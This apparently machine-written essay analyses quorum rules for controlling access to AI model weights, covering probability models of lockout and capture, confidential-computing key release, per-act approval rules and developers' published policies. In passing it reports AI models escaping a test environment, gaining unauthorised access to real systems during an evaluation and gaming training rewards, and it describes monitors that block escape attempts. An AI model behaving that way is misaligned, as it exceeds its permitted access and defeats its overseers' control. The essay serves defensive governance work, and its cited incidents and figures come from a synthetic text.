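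A quorum for model weights cannot and should not pass the walkaway test completely, because a company that could open the weights after every outsider had left could also open them while ignoring the outsiders. The test is useful for everything else, such as checking whether the model would keep serving customers, whether staff could still repair a broken server, and whether anyone could still shut the model down. If any of these depends on the full quorum, a refusal or a missing keyholder can do more damage than the company intended, and the outsiders have more bargaining power.

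The company should also check who can abolish the keyholders' role. Scroll's team has since dissolved its council by its own decision. L2BEAT thought the network's token holders should have voted on the change. It also considered the standard seven-day delay too short and would have preferred at least 30 days. If an AI company's board can abolish the outsiders' role on a week's notice, their veto can delay the board by only a week.

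## Choosing the size and composition of the quorum

Counting the people who must agree, or who must be missing, tells a company how a rule can fail but not how often it will. To work that out, the company needs to estimate how likely each keyholder is to be absent or corrupt. If each of n people fails independently with probability p, the chance that exactly j of them fail is

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

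where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. This is the binomial formula. Adding the results for j, j + 1 and so on up to n gives the chance that at least j people fail.

### Buterin's model of rollup councils

Buterin used this formula to ask when a rollup should trust its security council and when its software. He assumed that each council member has a 10 per cent chance of being "broken", meaning that they both sign things they shouldn't and fail to sign things they should.

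At Stage 0, any four of seven members control the rollup, so it fails if at least four are broken, which has a 0.27 per cent chance. At Stage 1, overriding the software takes six of eight members, so broken members can force a wrong result only if at least six are broken. The chance of that is 0.0023 per cent. But if the software fails, three broken members are enough to stop the council from repairing the damage, and the chance that at least three are broken is 3.8 per cent. The model does not include the council at Stage 2, so the rollup fails whenever its software does.

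If the software fails with probability x, the chance of failure at Stage 1 is about

0.0023% + 3.8% × x

This is lower than at Stage 0 if x is below about 7 per cent, and lower than at Stage 2 if x is above about 0.0024 per cent. A strict council is therefore by far the best choice for software of middling quality. Buterin concludes that Stage 0 is "pretty much never justified".

An AI company can't simply copy the six-of-eight rule. A rollup can use it because software handles routine operation and the council is needed only when something breaks. A company that encrypts its weights needs the keyholders every time it decrypts the weights. If each keyholder has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to approve, the figure Buterin uses, a six-of-eight rule would lock the company out on 3.8 per cent of attempts, 14 times as often as a four-of-seven rule would.

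Buterin calls his assumptions "very imperfect". Members may collude, or an attacker may coerce or hack them all in the same way. He thinks requiring approval from outsiders reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. L2BEAT, which reproduces his chart, warns that the probabilities people enter are subjective. In the model, a missing signature and a wrongful one also count as the same event. For model weights, they need separate estimates because a keyholder who is merely unavailable doesn't help a thief.

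### Five rules on the roster of nine

Suppose each of the nine keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of being absent when the company needs access, and a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to give a share to a usurper. The 10 per cent is Buterin's figure, and the 5 per cent matches ICANN's assumption about dishonest people in trusted roles. Neither is a measurement, and no data exist for keyholders of AI weights, so both figures are only illustrative. Even for cryptocurrency, where lost and stolen keys are common, *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) says that studies of how often keys fail are "critically missing".

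Under "one from each constituency", lockout occurs when all three members of any constituency are absent. This happens in a given constituency with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, so the chance of lockout across the three constituencies is 1 − 0.999³, or 0.30 per cent. Capture requires at least one corrupt member in every constituency. A given constituency has one with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent, and all three do with probability 0.143³, or 0.29 per cent. The table gives the results for all five rules.

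| Rule | Chance of lockout | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 9 | 0.0003% | 0.84% |
| One from each constituency | 0.30% | 0.29% |
| Any 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.0033% |
| 5 of 9, with at least one from each | 0.35% | 0.0029% |
| Any 7 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.000003% |

"Any 5 of 9" is less prone to both capture and lockout than "one from each constituency." Requiring the five to include someone from every constituency prevents only about one capture in seven, because five people who are corrupt for unrelated reasons usually meet that requirement anyway. The requirement also makes lockout four times as likely.

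The results are sensitive to the inputs. If corrupt keyholders also refused legitimate requests, the share of unavailable keyholders would rise from 10 to 15 per cent, and the chance of lockout under "any 5 of 9" would rise from 0.09 to 0.56 per cent.

The risk of lockout also depends on how absences are distributed among the groups, even when the average stays the same. Suppose outsiders are absent 20 per cent of the time, and directors and staff 5 per cent, so that the average is still 10. Lockout under "one from each" rises from 0.30 to 0.82 per cent, while under "any 5 of 9" it falls to 0.05 per cent. Reliability engineers call a rule built from group thresholds a two-stage k-out-of-n system, and *Optimal Assignment of Components to a Two-Stage k-Out-of-n System* studies how to distribute parts of unequal reliability among the groups. Putting one outsider in each group would cut lockout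 under "one from each" to 0.15 per cent, but a company can't do this because its groups exist to keep outsiders separate from directors and staff.

### Why a plain threshold wins when failures are independent

If keyholders are equally reliable and fail independently, no constituency rule can beat the best plain threshold. To see why, let R be the cost of a capture divided by the cost of a lockout, and consider whether to authorise one particular group of k people. Authorising it prevents a lockout if exactly those k people are available, which has probability 0.9ᵏ × 0.1⁹⁻ᵏ. It allows a capture if exactly those k people are corrupt, which has probability 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁹⁻ᵏ. The company should therefore authorise the group when R is less than the ratio of the two, which is

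18ᵏ × (2/19)⁹⁻ᵏ

This expression depends on the size of the group but not on who its members are. It equals 0.008 for a group of three, 1.36 for four, 232 for five, and about 39,700 for six. "Any 4 of 9" is therefore the best rule if a capture is between 0.008 and 1.36 times as bad as a lockout, "any 5 of 9" if it is between 1.36 and 232 times as bad, and "any 6 of 9" if it is between 232 and about 39,700 times as bad.

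Each additional person multiplies the ratio by 171, so a company can choose a quorum without knowing exactly how harmful each failure would be. "Any 5 of 9" is the right answer whether capture is five times or 200 times as harmful as lockout.

Engineers reached the same result by studying relays, which are switches that open and close on command. A relay can fail to close, as when an absent keyholder supplies no share, or fail to open, as when a corrupt keyholder supplies one to a usurper. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* gives conditions under which the best arrangement of such parts is a plain k-out-of-n rule, and applies them to juries as well as relays. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, gives a formula for the best threshold. If a is the chance of absence and c the chance of corruption, it is the smallest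 whole number that is at least

(ln β − n ln r) / ln(t/r), where r = a/(1 − c) and t = (1 − a)/c

With the inputs used here, this becomes (ln β + 20.26)/5.14. If β is 1, the result is 3.94, so the best rule is "any 4 of 9". Sah's β is the cost ratio R adjusted for how often each situation arises. A company that needs access every day but rarely faces a usurper should use a β well below R.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) applies similar mathematics to committees that approve projects. If a committee requires more votes, it accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. A simple majority is best if members are equally likely to make either mistake and a project chosen at random would break even. If more of the projects are bad, the committee should require more votes. If the committee grows, the number of votes required should increase, but by less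 than the number of new members. When the two mistakes are equally likely, it should increase by half the number of new members.

For the roster of nine, the best threshold is four rather than five if both kinds of error do equal harm, because absence is more common than corruption. The comparison with committees is limited, however, because Sah and Stiglitz assume that members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. Errors are plausibly independent when honest people misread a proposal, but much less so when a chief executive is trying to recruit them.

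### When keyholders fail together

The thefts from Ronin and Multichain suggest that one actor could control all the directors and staff. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of this. Under "any 5 of 9", the actor would already have six people, so the chance of capture is at least 2 per cent. Under a rule that requires an outsider's approval, the actor would also need a corrupt outsider. The chance that at least one of the three outsiders is corrupt is 14.3 per cent, so the chance of capture by this route is only 0.29 per cent (2% × 14.3%).

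In the second case, the directors and staff are independent again, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all the outsiders are unavailable at once, as ICANN's overseas officers were in April 2020. The table shows the chance of capture in the first case and of lockout in the second.

| Rule | Capture, with a 2% chance of shared control | Lockout, with a 1% chance that no outsider is available |
|---|---|---|
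| Any 3 of 9 | 2.8% | 0.002% |
| One from each constituency | 0.57% | 1.3% |
| Any 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 5 of 9, with at least one from each | 0.29% | 1.35% |
| Any 7 of 9 | 0.29% | 6.2% |

Shared control makes capture about 600 times as likely under "any 5 of 9". The group requirement did almost nothing when failures were independent, but under shared control it makes capture seven times less likely. It protects the weights as well as "any 7 of 9" does, with far fewer lockouts. However, a rule that needs an outsider locks the company out whenever the outsiders are all away, so its lockout rate is at least 1 per cent.

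Requiring an outsider is enough against an actor who controls both directors and staff. The rule "5 of 9, with at least one outsider" has a 0.29 per cent chance of capture, the same as the rule that also requires a director and a staff member. If absences are independent, its chance of lockout is 0.18 per cent instead of 0.35, because absences can leave fewer requirements unmet. The two extra requirements are worth having if the company also fears a different alliance, such as employees and outsiders who take the weights without any director. A company should therefore be able to name the alliance that each group requirement is meant to stop.

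### The break-even point

To choose between two rules, a company can compare their expected losses, which are

(chance of lockout × cost of lockout) + (chance of capture × cost of capture)

Compared with "any 5 of 9", the rule "5 of 9, with at least one from each" raises the probability of lockout by 0.266 percentage points. If failures are independent, it lowers the probability of capture by 0.00046 points. The group requirement is therefore worthwhile only if capture is more than about 575 times as harmful as lockout, which is the ratio of the two changes. Even then, "any 6 of 9" would be better.

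With a 2 per cent chance of shared control, the group requirement lowers the chance of capture by 1.7 percentage points, and the break-even ratio drops to 0.15. The requirement is then worthwhile unless lockout is more than about six times as harmful as capture. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that every outsider is unavailable, the break-even ratio rises to 0.67. The next table gives the range of R, the harm from capture relative to that from lockout, for which each of the five rules is best.

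| Assumptions | Any 3 of 9 | Any 5 of 9 | One from each | 5 of 9, with at least one from each | Any 7 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 575 | Never | 575 to 1,730 | Above 1,730 |
| 2% chance of shared control | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 1,760 | Above 1,760 |
| Shared control, and 1% chance of no outsiders | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.67 | Never | 0.67 to 1,750 | Above 1,750 |

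A company that considers capture ten times as bad as lockout should thus choose "any 5 of 9" if it believes that its keyholders fail independently, and add the group requirement if it believes there is a 2 per cent chance of shared control. That chance matters far more here than exactly how much worse capture is than lockout. For this company, the group requirement is worth adding if the chance of shared control is above about 0.03 per cent, or above about 0.13 per cent if the outsiders also have a 1 per cent chance of being unavailable together. Few companies could be confident that their chance of shared control is below either threshold.

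Estimating R takes some care because lockouts vary in severity. Most lockouts in the calculation come from temporary absence and might cause a few days' delay, while a permanent lockout could require retraining the model. A company should calculate the two separately, using its own estimate of how often keyholders permanently lose their shares.

The break-even ratio also depends on how often the company opens the weights. The lockout figures apply to each attempt, whereas the capture figures are easier to think of as covering a period, such as a year. If the company opens the weights 50 times a year, it has 50 chances to be locked out, and the ratio rises from 0.15 to about 8 with shared control alone, and from 0.67 to about 33 if the outsiders may also be unavailable together. Such frequent access is a reason either to drop the requirement that every constituency approve or to open the weights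 less often.

A long-lived key has the opposite effect, because it makes each capture more costly. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) calculates how large a penalty it takes to deter a group of colluders. If they can use a secret only once, the penalty has to match what they gain from that single use, v. If they can use it in every future period, it has to reach

v / (1 − δ)

where δ is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next period. With δ at 0.9, the penalty must be ten times as large. A company that protects every new model with the same key has the same problem, since one captured quorum would open all of them. It can limit the damage by giving each model its own key. A copied model also stays useful after the theft, but its value falls as newer models overtake it.

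### Even numbers and casting votes

Eyal's model of cryptocurrency wallets gives keys four possible states instead of just absent and corrupt. Each key is safe, lost (nobody has it), leaked (both the owner and an attacker have it) or stolen (only the attacker has it). A wallet fails if the owner can't open it or the attacker can. Eyal tested every possible rule for small numbers of keys. With three keys there are 18 rules, and the familiar "any 2 of 3" is best over a wide range of realistic probabilities.

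With four identical keys, the best rule often gives one key more weight than the others. The wallet opens with that key and any other, or with the remaining three together, a weighted rule written [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. This rule helps when an attacker steals two keys. Under "any 2 of 4" the attacker can open the wallet, and under "any 3 of 4" the owner can't open it with the two keys left. Under the weighted rule, the wallet fails only if the attacker has the heavier key, which is true of three of the six possible pairs.

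This is consistent with the proof that a plain threshold is best, in which a theft that also locks out the owner counts as two losses, while Eyal counts it as one failure. Nine keyholders don't need a casting vote anyway, because an odd number of people can't split evenly. Eyal finds that if theft is the only danger, adding a key to an odd number of keys doesn't improve security. A company with nine keyholders that wants more protection against corrupt ones who also refuse to help should therefore add two keyholders rather than one.

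Voting weights are also used in distributed computing, where computers that lose contact with one another must not make conflicting changes to shared data. Hector Garcia-Molina and Daniel Barbara analysed this problem in *How to Assign Votes in a Distributed System* (1985). A group of computers may act only if it has enough votes, and any two groups that may act must share a member. If four computers have one vote each, a group needs three votes to guarantee this overlap. If one computer gets a second vote, the threshold can stay at three. Any three computers can still act, any pair that includes the computer with two votes now can too, and any two groups that can act still overlap.

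Overlap between quorums is useful for keyholders as well. "Any 5 of 9" guarantees that any two quorums share at least one person. "One from each constituency" doesn't, because the nine people can form three separate groups of three that could each open the weights. Two rival groups could then issue new shares to different people and each claim to have appointed the rightful keyholders. Requiring at least five approvals in total, in addition to one from each constituency, prevents this.

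In vote assignment, every additional group that can act counts as an improvement, as long as any two groups share a member. By that standard, "any 5 of 9" is strictly better than "5 of 9, with at least one from each", since it accepts all the same groups and 18 more groups of five. This standard makes sense for computers that may crash but don't collude. For model weights, however, the 18 extra groups include some made up only of directors and staff, who could then approve access without an outsider.

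In *Asynchronous Authentication*, Mouallem and Eyal (2023) prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If two access rules differ, and neither always accepts or always refuses, each succeeds in some situation where the other fails. The best rule therefore depends on how likely each situation is, which a company has to estimate, even if only roughly. The proof covers only systems that can't wait for the rightful user to respond, so it doesn't apply to an approval service with a waiting period that gives keyholders time to object.

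### How many people to appoint

A company can reduce both lockout and capture by appointing more people and raising the number who must approve. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that an engineer can build a circuit as reliable as desired from enough unreliable relays. The table applies this idea to the outsiders, each of whom again has a 10 per cent chance of being absent and a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt.

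| Outsiders who must approve | Chance that too few are available | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 10% | 5% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.10% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.73% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.38% |

Moving from "1 of 3" to "2 of 5" halves the chance of lockout and cuts the chance of capture to about a sixth. Moving to "3 of 7" reduces both further. But requiring a second outsider without appointing more outsiders makes lockout 28 times as likely. For the roster of nine, with a 2 per cent chance of shared control and a minimum total of five, that change is worthwhile only if capture is about ten times as harmful as lockout.

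The proportion who must approve matters less than the size of the group and the number of approvals required. *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) treats rules with the same fraction as equivalent, such as "2 of 3" and "4 of 6", although it acknowledges that they may differ in practice. With the inputs used here, going from "2 of 3" to "4 of 6" cuts the chance of lockout from 2.8 to 1.6 per cent and the chance of capture from 0.73 to 0.009 per cent.

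Having more keyholders can make up for a good deal of carelessness, so a company that runs out of trustworthy people can still benefit from appointing others who are less careful. In one of Eyal's comparisons, a set of seven keys that each had a 3 per cent chance of loss failed about a tenth as often as a set of three keys that each had a 1 per cent chance, when every key had the same risk of theft. Mouallem and Eyal found that adding a few easily lost passwords to a wallet with well-kept keys made failure far less likely, provided the rule used them properly. An academic who often travels can therefore be a useful sixth or seventh outsider, though she would be a poor choice as the only one.

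Eyal's results also suggest whose approval the rule should always require. Suppose two keys each have a 5 per cent chance of loss and a 5 per cent chance of leaking, while a third is never lost but has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. The best rule requires the third key and at least one of the others. Requiring a key that is always available can't cause a lockout, even if that key is fairly likely to leak. An institution with staff on duty day and night is therefore a better candidate for a veto than an equally trustworthy individual who is hard to reach.

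Every additional keyholder adds the cost of vetting, equipment, a contract and regular drills. Sah and Stiglitz find that when members cost more, the best committee is smaller and requires fewer votes, but the number of votes required falls by less than the number of members. A company that can afford only five outsiders instead of seven should therefore lower the number of approvals it requires only slightly, if at all.

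Correlation sets a limit on what numbers can achieve. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that let AI agents trade with one another, calculates how much a committee's size is worth when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of members has a correlation of ρ, a committee of n people is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. With ρ at 0.2, nine people are worth about 3.5 and a hundred are worth 4.8. The figure never reaches five. *SoK* also shows that if each member errs with probability e, the majority of some committees will err with probability at least ρe, however large they are. With e at 5 per cent and ρ at 0.2, that is 1 per cent.

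This can happen if all the members rely on the same adviser or program one time in five, that adviser or program is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the members otherwise judge independently. Seven outsiders who all rely on one supplier's device would have this problem. In the table, going from five outsiders to seven lowers the chance that too few are available, from 0.05 per cent to 0.02 per cent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one fault disables every device, this gain is negligible, and the company would do better to buy some devices from a second supplier.

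## What the quorum controls once a model is running

A quorum controls only acts that require its key, and most of what a company does with a model doesn't require it. To answer customers, the company decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of many machines, where they stay readable for as long as the model runs. An engineer with access to those machines could copy the weights, retrain them or use the model in ways the keyholders would have refused, without asking any of the nine. This is the main technical objection to quorum rules for AI weights, and choosing a better mix of keyholders doesn't address it.

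The machines running a model may also belong to another company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed four ways it serves its best commercial model: its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The report also lists older models, fine-tuned versions, models that only employees use, and a version for national-security work that refuses fewer requests and whose use Anthropic did not monitor. A company like this has many sets of weights to protect, most of them in use.

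A model's answers can also reveal some of what the weights contain. xAI's safety policy warns that training another model on a system's written reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing power (excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models). Only limits on use can prevent this kind of copying, however well the company guards the weight file.

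### Releasing the key only to approved software

Most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the full weights, as RAND pointed out in 2024. A program can hold them and pass out only the answers. The reply to the objection is therefore to give the key to software instead of people, and to let the quorum decide which software qualifies. Processors that support confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is using it, can enforce this as follows:

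1. Engineers write the program that will serve the model and calculate its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The quorum approves the fingerprint, and a key-release service adds it to a list.
3. When a server starts, its processor calculates the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
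4. The key-release service checks the signature, looks for the fingerprint on the list and makes sure that the message is not a recording of an old one.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights key so that only this processor can read it, and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the machine's administrators cannot read.

A frontier model runs on many chips at once, so all of them, and the connections between them, need the same protection.

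Under this arrangement, the keyholders act when somebody wants to change the program, the model or the list, but they don't have to meet each time a server restarts. If an engineer adds a function that exports the weights, the fingerprint changes and the servers running the new version don't receive a key.

The fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is safe. An outside keyholder needs a reviewer who can read the source code, compile it independently and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint. Otherwise she is relying on the company's engineers' word that the program is safe, which is roughly the position Bybit's signers were in. The company can make the review manageable by keeping the approved program small. The program only has to load the weights, run the calculation and return text. Billing, customer accounts and web pages can run on other machines and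 change daily without the quorum's approval.

### Who the keyholders still have to trust

The arrangement depends on the manufacturer's signature, because anyone who controls the signing keys can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one and receive the key to the weights. A government might compel the manufacturer to help, or a thief might extract the signing key from a single chip. Researchers have broken several designs of this kind, often by tampering with the hardware, so the keyholders also have to trust anyone with physical access to the machines.

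The administrators of the key-release service could add a fingerprint of their own to the list of approved programs. To prevent this, the company can run the service on protected hardware too, with software that accepts changes to the list only if the quorum has signed them. The quorum then has to approve changes to that software. It also has to remove old programs promptly, because an attacker can deliberately start a version with a known flaw as long as it remains on the list.

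One company may fill several of these roles. Amazon develops the models, runs the data centres and designs some of the hardware. Its safety policy, as METR quotes it, describes machines with confidential-computing properties throughout and keys held in Amazon's own key management service. These measures can protect the weights against a rogue engineer, but every administrator involved answers to the same leadership. A developer that rents machines from another company has somewhat more protection against its own chief executive, who cannot give orders to that company's staff.

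It is also unclear whether such hardware can cover research and training as well as serving. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company considered studying whether confidential computing could cover all of a model's research and development. It also considered a pilot in which everyone, including researchers, would work with models through an interface and never handle the raw weights. The company chose two other projects.

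By October, Anthropic (2026) had built a prototype that checks whether a running model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. A check like this could reveal that somebody was serving a different version from the one the keyholders approved, but not that somebody had copied the approved version.

### A quorum for each act

Once software controls the key, the company can set a separate rule for each use of a model. The table lists suggested rules for the roster of three directors, three staff and three outsiders. These rules assume an approval service, which can distinguish between purposes.

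| Act | Who approves | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Routine serving | Any 5 of 9, every three months | Named model, software and data centres |
| Fine-tuning | Any 2 staff | Approved training software; the result stays locked |
| Serving a retrained model or changing the software | One from each constituency | Only after agreed safety tests |
| Using a version without safeguards | 5 of 9, with at least one from each | Named users, a sealed environment, expiry within days |
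| Copying the weights out | 5 of 9, with at least one director, one employee and two outsiders | Named destination |
| Deleting the last copy | Any 7 of 9 | 30-day wait |
| Emergency stop | Any 1 for a day, any 3 for a week | One use per person each quarter |

Copying the weights out requires the strictest mix of approvers because nobody can reverse it. An actor who controls all the directors and staff would need two corrupt outsiders instead of one. Requiring a second outsider also makes lockout more likely, but a company can accept that risk because it seldom copies the weights out.

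Fine-tuning can require few approvals only if the training software keeps the resulting model encrypted. Two employees could then produce a version without safeguards but could not run it. Separating training from use is difficult because some kinds of training have the model carry out tasks with real tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after models broke out of a test environment in 2026, the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. The approved training software would need similar limits to prevent anyone from using the model under the pretext of training it.

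Training also needs quick access to older weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed that a model in training had begun to game its rewards, and rolled it back three days to a saved copy. Requiring an outsider's approval to load that copy would have delayed this safety measure. The training software should therefore be able to reload its own saved copies without approval.

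Versions without safeguards pose a similar problem, because safety testers use them regularly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The outside evaluator's test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet. A quorum asked to approve "testing by an outside evaluator" would probably have agreed. The approval should therefore cover the environment as well as the people, and lapse unless somebody confirms before each test that the environment is sealed. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to make that check.

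Deletion is sometimes a safety measure too. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, which METR quotes, committed the company to deleting a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately by other means. But a usurper might delete a model to destroy evidence, or a saboteur to ruin the company. Stopping the model and locking the file is usually enough in an emergency, and it gives seven people time to decide whether to delete the weights.

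If the company also splits the key into shares, it cannot make deletion require more keyholders than the smallest group that can block access, whatever the approval service requires. Keyholders who can block access by withholding their shares can block it permanently by erasing them. If the key is split so that each constituency must take part, the three outsiders could destroy every stored copy this way, but not a copy already running in a server's memory.

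### Why stopping should take fewer people than starting

If the company stops a model unnecessarily, it loses some hours of business, but stopping too late may allow harm that nobody can undo. Emergencies also leave no time to gather a quorum. Suppose each keyholder has only a 30 per cent chance of answering within half an hour, which seems plausible at night, and, as before, a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt.

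| People needed to stop the model | Chance that too few answer in time | Chance that enough are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 9 | 4% | 37% |
| Any 2 of 9 | 20% | 7% |
| Any 3 of 9 | 46% | 0.8% |
| One from each constituency | 72% | 0.3% |
| Any 5 of 9 | 90% | 0.003% |

A rule suited to opening the weights would fail to stop the model in most emergencies. But the last column lends some support to the objection that making the model easy to stop gives keyholders another power. If any keyholder can halt the model at will, the chance that at least one of them would do it for a bribe is better than one in three. A keyholder could also threaten to halt the model to win concessions, and a director could halt it to embarrass a rival before a board meeting.

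Stopping a model can be dangerous. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so anyone who can stop one of these models may be able to switch off the company's defences. The company should list the models that do security work separately and require at least three people to stop one.

Short stops that expire automatically answer much of the objection. If each keyholder can impose one one-day pause per quarter, a corrupt keyholder can stop the model for only one day that quarter, and all three outsiders acting in turn can stop it for three. Longer stops should require more people. Engineers on duty should also be able to stop a model without holding a share, because they are likely to notice a problem first. Some stops need no one's approval. Anthropic has deployed a monitor that, when a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment,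 blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI applies a similar asymmetry to training and testing. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so silence or disagreement leads to a pause. Restarting has been slower. After the 2026 incident, the company considered each piece of work separately before letting it resume, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August.

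The quorum can stop a model that is already running if the key-release service issues permission for only an hour at a time. A server that fails to renew its permission erases the weights from its memory, so the model stops within the hour. But any fault in the service that lasts more than an hour also takes down every server.

### What developers have published

Anthropic has described its approval system in the most detail. In July 2023, it called on AI companies to adopt "multi-party authorization", under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and anyone who needs access must ask a co-worker, give a business reason and accept a time limit. It noted that large technology companies already worked this way and argued that even small AI companies could.

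By May 2025, Anthropic had automated such a rule for its own weights. An employee who wants access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation. The permission then expires. The report presents this mainly as protection against a thief taking over one employee's account. The February 2026 risk report describes the same control and specifies that the second person is also an employee. Anthropic removed some details before publication, for public safety.

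Anthropic doesn't claim that the two-person rule stops senior insiders. Both reports exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the security standard covers, and define them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. That definition includes everyone who could make a request under the rule.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights, alongside encryption, monitoring and logs. It does not specify how many people must approve or who they are. In a 2025 document on building data centres with foreign governments, OpenAI said that no person or body would gain access to its models without its "direct approval". OpenAI does not need an outside partner's consent under this arrangement.

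None of these documents names constituencies or gives an outsider a vote on access to the weights. The same is true of the passages on weight security that METR collected in December 2025 from eleven developers' policies. Meta would limit access to its most dangerous models to "a small number of experts", Nvidia to essential personnel, and Microsoft mostly to core research, safety and security teams. These rules determine who may use the weights but don't require those people to agree with one another. This is weak evidence, though, because policies leave out detail. For example, the passage from Anthropic's policy doesn't mention the company's two-person rule, which it had already described publicly.

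The closest thing to a role-based rule is in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but it covers a different decision. Two company employees, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, could approve temporary safeguards when the company could not immediately put the required ones in place.

Outsiders are gaining access to information instead. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators who see more of its models and internal information than external evaluators usually do. It also shares its unredacted safety roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. A company that wanted keyholders from several constituencies could start with groups like these.

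RAND's 2024 report has influenced how developers describe their security. According to METR, Google DeepMind uses security levels in line with RAND's. It recommends the second level for several dangerous capabilities, the third for models that greatly speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that could automate that research, but emphasises that the whole field would have to adopt the fourth level. Magic, a smaller developer, committed to basing its measures on RAND's recommendations.

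Later RAND research examined who should enforce such measures. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They set out four options for AI: mandatory government standards, conditions for selling to the federal government, industry certification, and voluntary cooperation. They expect mandatory standards to provide the most security, including against hostile states, and to burden companies the most. That option includes inspections and whistleblower protections, which would also make it harder for a company's leadership to bypass a quorum without outsiders finding out.

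Current law doesn't go that far. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR also excerpts, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers insiders, but the excerpt does not specify who must authorise a transfer, so a company could comply while leaving that decision to its chief executive.

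### What the delay would cost

A colleague on the same shift may approve a request within minutes, but an outsider will usually take longer. Suppose directors and staff each reply at a random time within one day of a request, and outsiders within three days. A request that needs one person from each constituency then takes about 20 hours on average, mostly spent waiting for the first outsider. If the company changes its approved software once a week and can do nothing useful while it waits, it loses about six weeks a year. If it makes a change every day, it will barely have one request approved before it makes the next.

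Hasty approval is probably a greater danger than delay. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training. Keyholders who receive a request every day may start approving requests in the same way, and an outsider who approves everything adds delay but no protection. Reserving the mixed quorum for rare acts saves time and makes each approval more meaningful.

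Companies accept large expenses and delays when they see a threat. OpenAI wrote that its stricter research environments had "incurred great cost and delays", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI spent that money on isolation and monitoring, and a sceptic could reasonably argue that it would buy more security there than in a mixed quorum.

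### The case for ordinary controls

Limits on outgoing data show why the sceptic may be right. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the company lets a group of servers send out only one megabyte a second. That is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, but copying the weights out would take 23 days. The limit protects the weights while a model is running, which a quorum over the stored key does not, and it takes none of the keyholders' time. Anthropic had introduced a preliminary version by May 2025, one of more than 100 new controls.

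Anthropic's main security push in 2026 relied on similar measures. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing weights. Automated accounts matter here because software that already has access to the weights doesn't need a keyholder's approval. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

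These controls probably protect better against hackers and junior employees than a mixed quorum would, and a quorum without them is easy to bypass. The controls are much weaker against the chief executive, who can order an exception and may be able to have the record of it deleted.

A company could close part of this gap without giving outsiders a key by sending them the logs as they are written, in a form that nobody at the company can later change. The outsiders would learn of an improper export within minutes and could alert a regulator, without ever delaying a legitimate request. But the weights would already have left the company, so the outsiders need to be able to refuse an export beforehand.
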